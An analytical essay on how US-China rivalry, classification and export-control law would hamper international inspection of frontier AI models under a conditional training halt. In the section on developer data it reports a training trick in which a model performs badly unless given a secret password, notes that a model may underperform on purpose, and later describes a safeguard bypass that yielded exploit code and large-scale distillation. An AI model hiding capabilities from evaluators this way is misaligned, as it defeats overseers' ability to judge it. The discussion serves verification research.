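# When AI developers are national champions: how company secrets become state secrets, and what that does to international inspection

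## What an international body would need to see, and who may keep it secret

A few private companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies hide their methods from one another, as firms in many industries do. Their governments have begun to guard the same information from other countries, because they see AI as a source of economic and military strength and their own developers' success as a national interest. This secrecy makes arms control harder, because if governments ever agreed to stop AI development at a dangerous point, someone outside the company, and probably outside the country, would have to inspect what it had built.

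Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training new models once any model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. This is a conditional halt, an agreed duty to stop or pause training once AI reaches a stated capability. Some months later, an American company finishes a model and keeps it in-house. Beijing suspects that the model has this capability, and the company denies it. An international body must now issue a capability finding, a formal conclusion about whether the model has the stated capability. The same problem would arise if the two countries were swapped.

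*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how to police a halt, describes a possible verification authority as a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries. Under that arrangement, some of the people reading the American company's files would represent China.

As of December 2026, no such agreement exists, and neither does the body. The United States and China have agreed only to more limited steps. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though the meeting produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The plan was to share testing methods and create a direct alert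 line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Sharing testing methods falls well short of letting the other side run the tests. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side had explained how this would work when Udinmwen (2026) reported it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

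Researchers have drafted more ambitious texts. The fullest is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who concede that the political will for it does not exist. Unlike the halt in the example, theirs is triggered by the amount of computation used in training. It bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. (The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>.) An inspector enforcing that rule counts computation and can ignore what the model can do. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and that the same amount produces more capability every year as methods improve. A capability trigger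 is tied more directly to the danger, but it requires somebody to examine the model.

### The developer data that could settle the matter

Developer data is what an AI company holds about its models. Six kinds are relevant to the example: test results, supervised use of the model, the model's weights, records of the computing used in training, training methods, and incident reports.

The company's own test results are the easiest to hand over. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of how much detail a company can share, from yes-or-no statements to full internal reports and transcripts. Near the least detailed end, OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement may be worth something to a friendly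 evaluator, but it would hardly satisfy a rival government.

So the body would want to test the model directly. Its testers could give the model hacking tasks on the company's machines, ideally using a version without safety training, because otherwise they could not always tell whether the model was refusing a task or unable to do it. These tests could still miss a hidden ability. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a training process that makes a model perform badly unless the query contains a secret password. Testers without the password would conclude that the model was mediocre at hacking and clear it.

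To catch a trick like that, the body needs deeper access. One option is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model. With access to the weights, or to the model's internal workings through a controlled connection, testers can train the model a little further and see whether a hidden skill appears. The body could also read the training code, where the password mechanism would have to be.

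Training-compute records address a different risk, that the body is inspecting the wrong model. Developers keep many versions at once, including research models that the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that an audit can correctly find a flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the same company. Records of which chips ran which jobs make such a system harder to hide. Computing power is finite, so the more of it the company can account for, the smaller any hidden training run must be. An inspector can also check a record by re-running part of the job, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives as an example of verification.

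Incident reports are easy to overlook, but they cover what the model did outside of tests. The body could learn more from a report that the model got into a system it was never meant to reach than from test scores.

How much of this the body needs depends on whether it is trying to establish that a model has a capability or that it lacks one. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of several kinds. In the example, one successful break-in would establish that the model is above the threshold, but a failed attempt would not establish that it is below, since the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose. A company that truthfully reports its model is below the threshold may therefore have to open more of its files than a company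 whose model is plainly above it.

Each item also carries a cost to whoever hands it over, and the cost differs with the reader.

| Developer data | What it could reveal to a competitor | What it could reveal to a rival military |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model's strengths and gaps, and how the company measures them | Which attacks the model can carry out; in full transcripts, how to carry them out |
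| Supervised use of the model | Quality on chosen tasks; with detailed outputs, clues to the model's size and design | What the model was built for and where it fails |
| Model weights | The finished product, ready to run or adapt | The capability itself, with safeguards that a new owner can strip out |
| Training-compute records | Spending, number of chips, timing of the next model | The scale of the country's computing and, if records give locations, possible targets |
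| Training methods | Research that a rival could copy | A way to build an equivalent model at home |
| Incident reports | Product faults and security lapses | Weaknesses that may still work against systems in use |

The competitor column is better supported by evidence than the military one. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that a tester can reverse-engineer details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its next words. They add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. At least two frontier companies have also had research secrets stolen, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

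The military column is mostly reasoning about what could happen. In its most vivid example, Harack and colleagues imagine a foreign tester slipping a question into an evaluation to learn whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The answer would expose a possible weak point in the other side's forces. Nobody has reported such an incident, and the example applies best to a model with military uses, but it shows why a government might worry about an inspection even if the inspectors only ask questions and take nothing away.

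People disagree about how sensitive the less dramatic items are. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for publishing more because most or all frontier companies in both countries probably already understand the industry-level technical metrics. Villasenor (2025), in *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership*, told a congressional subcommittee that overly broad reporting rules would create opportunities for economic espionage. Both can be right, because an industry-wide figure reveals far less than one company's training code. This is a problem for the halt case, because the body has to judge one particular model and needs data specific to it, while the argument for publishing applies mainly to industry-wide data.

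### Trade secrets and state secrets

Most of the items in the table begin as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not public, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect but may choose to disclose. A state secret, usually called classified information in the United States, is information whose disclosure a government forbids on national-security grounds, whoever produced it. The same page of training code can be both, in which case its owner is no longer free to disclose it.

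A company can decide for itself what to treat as a trade secret, without registering it or getting approval. It protects the secret by limiting access and having employees sign confidentiality agreements. Only officials with legal authority can decide what is a state secret. US classification generally covers only information that the government owns, controls or had produced, so an official's decision alone is not enough to classify a company's private research. Export controls, which limit what a company may show foreigners, can apply to unclassified data.

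The owner of a trade secret can publish it, sell it, or show it to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement that preserves its legal protection. A company can't make those choices about a state secret, even if its own engineers wrote every line. Only the government can release the information or clear someone to read it, and it would be very unusual for any government to clear an inspector who answers to a rival power.

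Trade-secret law punishes people who steal the information or break a confidence. US law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret for commercial gain, and up to fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. An owner that discloses its own secret commits no offence under that law, though it may lose legal protection and money. If the information is a state secret, the company's own staff can commit a crime by disclosing it. In the United States, passing national-defence information to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment, and in some cases death. An executive who would willingly negotiate with inspectors over a trade secret is unlikely to negotiate when facing those penalties.

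The last difference is whether an outsider can test the claim of secrecy. A company that sues over a stolen trade secret has to persuade a court that the information qualifies, and the defendant can argue that it was already public or that the company was careless with it. A judge can also order a company to disclose a trade secret to the other side under protective conditions. Courts question governments' secrecy claims much less. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal to hand over its report on a fatal bomber crash, although no judge had read the report. American judges do sometimes review secrecy claims, usually with deference, but in China the secrecy authorities, rather than the courts, decide whether something is a state secret. An international body would be in a weaker position than a domestic judge. If a government said that a model's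 weights were secret, the body would have little means of checking whether disclosure would be dangerous or the government was using secrecy as an excuse.

The two kinds of secrecy also reinforce each other politically. Villasenor's testimony concerned ordinary company secrets, but the subcommittee had titled its hearing "Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race", and he called trade secrets "a vital pillar of U.S. AI pre-eminence". Linking trade secrets to national strength does not legally make them state secrets, but once officials accept the link, a company's commercial reason for refusing inspection becomes a national reason too.

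### What makes a company a national champion

The label "national champion" describes the companies for which that link is strongest. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal use it for private firms that have dominance and market power and that the United States might rely on to stay ahead of China. They would rather the government owned and ran some AI infrastructure and regulated the private industry more like a public utility. A broader definition is more useful for a comparison with China. Under it, a national champion is a company that its government supports, protects or directs because it regards the company's success as a national interest.

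A company can be a national champion to different degrees. At one end, the government offers subsidies, cheap credit or large contracts, and managers still run the business. Further along, officials influence what the company builds, whom it may sell to or who sits on its board. At the other end, the state owns the company. A government that controls the company can waive both kinds of secrecy, as owner of the trade secret and as guardian of the state secret.

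How much support a company receives is a poor guide to how much it must keep secret, though. A company that has never taken a subsidy may still need an export licence before a foreign inspector can see its weights. A heavily supported company may publish its weights, but the other rows of the table can still contain secrets. As Villasenor observes, even "open" models involve trade secrets. Who can admit the inspectors depends on which rules cover each kind of data.

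In the halt case, a company free to decide would weigh the risk of leaks against its reputation, its customers and the chance to continue training once the body had cleared its model. Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets, might be enough to persuade it. A government would also consider military plans, espionage and its bargaining position with the rival country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) predicts that worries about access, verification and relative advantage will trouble even the two countries' safety talks, which are far less intrusive than an inspection. But unlike a company, a government that wants an agreement badly enough can order a reluctant developer to admit inspectors. It is therefore unclear what changes when the government, rather than the company, decides whether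 to show the data, and any conditional halt would depend on the answer.

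## Contracts, shareholdings and disputes that tie US developers to the government

The US government buys models from leading AI developers, argues with them over how it may use the models, and helps them get power, land and export markets. It has also talked about taking shares in them, but by December 2026 it had not announced a shareholding in any. Buying models does the most to turn a company's information into state secrets. The other ties mostly give officials leverage over a company or a reason to care what it discloses.

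### Defence and intelligence contracts

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. It reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and servers (German, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, 2026). National-security users had their own versions, called Claude Gov, from March 2025, and that July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Those dates come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received agreements also worth up to $200 million each at around the same time.

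Until early 2026 Claude was one of very few models approved for classified networks. Then the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September. Michael called relying on one model a mistake. Users of Maven, a military system that Palantir supplies, now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. With classified work spread across more developers, an international inspector would run into state secrets at more companies.

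A contract creates those secrets fairly mechanically. To do classified work, a developer first needs a facility clearance, which requires it to accept federal rules on storing secret material, submit its senior managers to vetting and disclose any foreign ownership. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months and ended in a Top Secret clearance. Each classified contract then specifies which parts of the work are secret. If the company's engineers write a report on how the model handled a secret task, the report is classified because they produced it for the government.

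Anthropic trained Claude mainly for commercial customers, and selling officials the use of a copy does not give them control of the original. Under the contracts alone, the weights of the commercial model therefore remain a trade secret. Claude Gov is harder to classify, because Anthropic made it for national-security users. Outsiders know little about the contract terms, and The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

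Developers receive less secret material from the military than one might expect. Anthropic hands over its model, and the Pentagon and its contractors test and run it. The company can't read the military's prompts, or alter or switch off the model once the military has installed it. Secret documents also usually stay outside the model. German describes systems that keep them in a separate library, fetch only passages the user is cleared to see, and give those to the model for a single answer. Nothing enters the weights, and many of these systems delete the exchange afterwards. If the Pentagon trained models on classified data, which it has reportedly discussed, the government would have a good reason to classify the weights, because a model can repeat what it learned in training.

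This arrangement is awkward for a conditional halt. The best evidence of what the hacking model in the example can do might come from its work for an intelligence agency. The developer might not have that evidence, so opening all its files to inspectors could still leave the question unanswered. Something close to this may already have happened. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are right, an inspection body with Chinese staff that asked for the results would be asking about an operation against China.

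### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

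Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allow the department to exclude suppliers whose products might expose sensitive systems to sabotage or subversion. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed with each other.

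In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misapplied the statute. She was struck that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. She was also struck by an email about a draft contract that Michael sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

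A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the military considered authorised, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The two judges' views of the risk conflict less than they seem to, because Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot touch a model the military is already running, while Katsas was concerned with how the company designs the model.

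On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, whatever the California court decided about the other statute.

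The government had firm control over its own purchasing and could remove Claude from its networks, but it had much less control over the company and could not get the clause it wanted. It never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the courts would have let it impose the terms. It still wanted the product, and White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Mythos. Even Thayer (2026), who defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, though he argues that a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses.

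The dispute was about the military's use of Claude. Hegseth demanded unrestricted access, which is different from a power to decide who else may see the weights. Losing the contracts also did not release Anthropic's cleared staff from their duty to keep secrets. But the dispute matters for inspection, because it gives other developers an idea of how the government might respond if they defied it on a security question. If one of them let an international body read its training code without asking Washington, the Pentagon could exclude the company, arguing that inspectors appointed by China now knew the model's weak points.

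Nobody has tried to label a developer a supply-chain risk for admitting foreign inspectors, but that seems at least as close to the ordinary meaning of the term as a quarrel over contract terms. Lin's ruling might not help the developer much, since it rested heavily on the right to criticise the government, and admitting inspectors isn't criticism. Anthropic complains in its petition that the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). If the appeals ruling stands, a developer with military customers would be reckless to let foreign inspectors in without permission, even to see files it legally owns.

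### Shareholdings: what the government has taken and what people have proposed

The government has taken shares only in other industries, including chips, steel, quantum computing and mining. Its talks about AI developers had produced no announced deal by December 2026.

| Company | Status | What the government holds or might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Done in August 2025 | About 10% of the shares |
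| U.S. Steel | Done in 2025 | A "golden share", with a veto over plant closures and certain other decisions |
| IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other firms in quantum computing | Agreed in May 2026 | Shares in return for $2.013 billion in grants |
| OpenAI | Proposed; talks at an early stage in July 2026 | 5% of the shares |
| Anthropic | The company and the administration deny discussing it | Nothing |

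In June 2026 Trump described a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" of the AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) collects reports that White House officials had by then been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and the returns might pay a dividend to American households. A month later the Financial Times reported that the stake could be 5%, which *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued at $42.6 billion. The plan could extend to other developers and may need an act of Congress. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn why the government didn't take shares in the AI companies as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake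 in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

A 5% government holding would do little by itself to turn a company's secrets into state secrets. Shareholders don't own a company's information, and a small shareholder has no general right to see training code. When Intel announced the government's stake, it described the government as a passive owner with no board seat or special rights to information. A golden share could matter much more. If OpenAI gave the government a veto over releasing its weights to foreigners, for example, officials could block an inspection without classifying anything. Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether officials will ask AI companies for a golden share.

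Even a passive stake would change the government's incentives. A halt that stopped OpenAI from training its next model would cut the value of the government's shares. If the dividend went ahead, households would lose money too. I expect this would make officials slower to accept a finding that a model had crossed the threshold, although the effect is probably small compared with that of their military concerns.

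### Power, sites, chips and exports

AI developers need things that the government can supply or hold up. The Cairo Review lists chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and open federal land to them. Another order created a programme to promote exports of American AI systems. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which have long histories in nuclear-weapons work. A data centre inside a guarded nuclear reservation would be hard for a foreign inspector to enter, even if a private company owned all the chips.

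The government seldom names a price for this help, although it has charged the chipmaker Nvidia a cut of some of its sales. Model developers give the government early access, free assistance and a say over launches. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and gave national-security customers free help securing critical software. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got the go-ahead for a broad release about two weeks later.

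The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such requests are voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen the government use export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. The organisation is a critic of the administration and is inferring OpenAI's motives, but the timing supports its account. Government testing also creates more state secrets. The benchmarks are classified under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on reviewing powerful models before release, as Forrest points out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026). A developer could therefore know that its model had passed the government's threshold but be unable to tell an inspector what the threshold was.

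### Does this amount to soft nationalization?

The Cairo Review argues that the developers will stay in private hands but come to resemble defence contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. In its account, control grows in three stages. Officials first want to see what the companies are building, then to approve certain training runs and launches, and later to bring the companies into classified work and direct some of their computing. An outright takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or after a crisis. Parts of the argument are forecasts, but the GPT-5.6 launch fits the second stage well, and the classified contracts at least begin the third.

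The evidence on ownership suggests weaker ties to the government. Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the developers. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market and sold about $81 billion of shares, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 400 times the maximum value of a $200 million Pentagon agreement. A listing also reduces secrecy somewhat, because a public company has to tell investors about risks that could affect its value. But securities rules keep classified information out of company filings, so shareholders learn about trade secrets only in outline and learn nothing about state secrets.

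Anthropic's lawsuits are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, since a company under state control would not normally sue the defence secretary, let alone win, as Anthropic did in one court. Its foreign business provides evidence both for and against the claim. In June it offered Mythos 5, the successor to the first Mythos, to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it considered the model a secret weapon. Days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control order barring foreigners from the model, and the company had to suspend it for everyone until the government relented a few weeks later.

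"Soft nationalization" is a reasonable name for the government's growing say over who uses a model and when, but it misleadingly suggests that Washington could simply disclose the files of a company it had partly absorbed. The government does have some power to demand information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results to Washington, but sharing them with an international body that has Chinese staff would be very different. Without a new law, inspecting an American developer might require the government's consent to reveal state secrets and the company's consent to reveal trade secrets, and either could refuse.

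The Cairo Review lists events that it expects to push Washington towards tighter control, the first being a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology or automated research. The same kind of threshold would trigger a conditional halt, so the international body could be asking to see the model just as the government was taking charge of it.

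## What US law forbids a developer to show foreigners

No American law makes frontier models secret as a class. A developer that wanted to show its files to a foreign inspector would have to check several laws, which lawmakers wrote to deal with weapons, patents, exports and espionage. Whether it could share a file would depend on what the file contained.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs ordinary classification. It lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or had produced. "Control" means the originating agency's power to regulate who sees the information, so officials do not control a company's files just because they have power over the company. The information also has to fall into one of the order's categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods, and the official has to be able to describe the damage that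 disclosure would do.

If the company in the halt example trained its hacking model with its own money and chips, officials can't classify the weights under this order, however dangerous the model is. If the National Security Agency (NSA) tests the model and writes a classified report, only the report becomes a state secret. The government could change this by buying the weights or paying for a special version. A president could also rewrite the order without Congress, though classifying private research would probably raise constitutional objections about speech and property.

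### Nuclear data and secret patents

Congress went further for nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which its 1954 replacement kept in revised form. The category covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret before any official has looked at it, no matter who produced it.

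The clearest private example is SILEX, a uranium enrichment process that the Australian company Silex Systems developed in the 1990s. A laser excites molecules containing uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, so that a plant can separate them from molecules containing the heavier uranium-238. In 2001 the US Energy Department determined that parts of the process were Restricted Data. This seems to be the only publicly known case of the department applying that label to privately produced information. Silex Systems kept its technology and went on developing it with American partners, but it could no longer choose whom to tell about the restricted parts.

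Officials could classify SILEX because a law on uranium enrichment had existed for decades. Congress has passed nothing similar for hacking or automated research, so a frontier model has no equivalent status. The Atomic Energy Act might still cover some of a model's outputs. Accurate details of a bomb design might be Restricted Data even if the model that produced them had learned only from public sources. The Energy Department's nuclear-security agency has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test for this risk, and an inspector who asked for transcripts of those tests could expect a refusal based on nuclear secrecy rather than trade secrets.

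Even in the nuclear case, the government's power over private information is legally uncertain. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from unclassified sources. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the ban was constitutional.

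The government can also use patent law to keep a private inventor's work secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in it. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. At the end of fiscal year 2022, 6,057 orders were in force, up from 5,135 in 2010. Most concern inventions in which the government already had a stake.

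This law matters little for the halt case because it applies only once somebody files a patent application. A patent normally requires its owner to publish how the invention works, and a leading developer strongly prefers not to publish its best training methods. If it keeps them as trade secrets instead, the patent office has no application to suppress.

### Export controls and the deemed export

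Export controls matter much more here. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, and they apply to goods, software and technology even if the government has no claim to those items. *Technology* here includes information needed to develop, produce or use a product. BIS could therefore require a licence for a page of training code that no official could classify.

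Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. If a Chinese inspector and a French colleague read controlled training code in a San Francisco office, the developer would have exported it to both China and France. An international team could therefore need permission for each nationality among its members.

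In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed models to the export control list if their training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government stopped requiring a licence for closed weights as a category.

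Published weights are exempt under an older rule, which generally excludes from the export regulations any information and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Harvard Law Review connects this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, since a licence requirement can't keep a file from one foreigner when everyone else can download it. It covers only what the developer has published, so the training code and test records behind an open-weight model may still fall under the regulations. If the government restored a control like the one of January 2025, a developer could publish its weights to the whole world without a licence but would need one to share them privately with a single foreign inspector.

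### Espionage law and distillation

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under this law for taking confidential files on the company's AI computing systems. A developer that invited inspectors in would not break this law. The law could also help an inspection by deterring inspectors from copying more than the agreement allowed. But international officials often have immunity for their official acts, so an agreement would have to say when an inspector could be prosecuted.

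The older espionage statutes are less reassuring because they cover information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. Prosecutors might argue that this includes the weights of a powerful hacking model. That argument would be weak against a company that had openly shown its own commercial product to an agreed inspector, but few executives would want to test it.

Distillation is harder to fit into these laws. It means copying a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House's science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised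 to share information with developers. In June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which made it official policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", and told the attorney general to prioritise cases of AI-assisted hacking.

These measures did not make distillation a crime. Someone who distils a model sees the same answers as any customer, and US trade-secret law allows people who obtained a product honestly to work out its secrets by studying it. False identities make a fraud case easier, and the government's position depends more on how the distiller got access than on the copying.

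The concern about distillation also applies to testing by an inspection body, because its testers would send the model questions and keep the answers, and a rival could train on the transcripts. But a few thousand test questions would be a tiny fraction of the traffic that Anthropic described, so limiting the number of queries and who keeps the transcripts could solve much of the problem. It is harder to settle whether using a model remotely counts as receiving an export. In June 2026, the government acted as if it did.

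### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

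The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. According to David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, the government's case was that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused (summarised in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor, and said that other public models could find them too.

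At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

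Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that customers had a similar problem. A company might make a deemed export if its internal software passed a foreign employee's requests to Claude, even if the employee never logged in to Claude. An inspection body that used a restricted model in its own tools would have to watch for the same thing.

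On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he had allowed Mythos 5 to go to more than 100 American institutions, listed in an annex to his letter. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not mention Fable, so for a few days some users had Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, while nobody had Fable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also removed the licence requirement for deemed exports. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

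In the meantime, Anthropic added a filter that it said, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. That supports its claim that the technique gave attackers little they did not already have, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It also promised officials earlier access to future models, faster reports of security problems and computing power for government research.

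### Why lawyers doubted the order

Commerce issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national everywhere.

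One of the two legal grounds that Commerce gave was a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how that regulation justified a restriction broad enough to cut off a Canadian lawyer or a French nurse. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of it.

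The other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of Congress from both parties asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process they believed the act required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

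A more basic doubt was whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights, architecture or source code. In published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. Commerce could have answered that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. A theoretical possibility of extraction therefore seems a weak basis for calling every answer an export.

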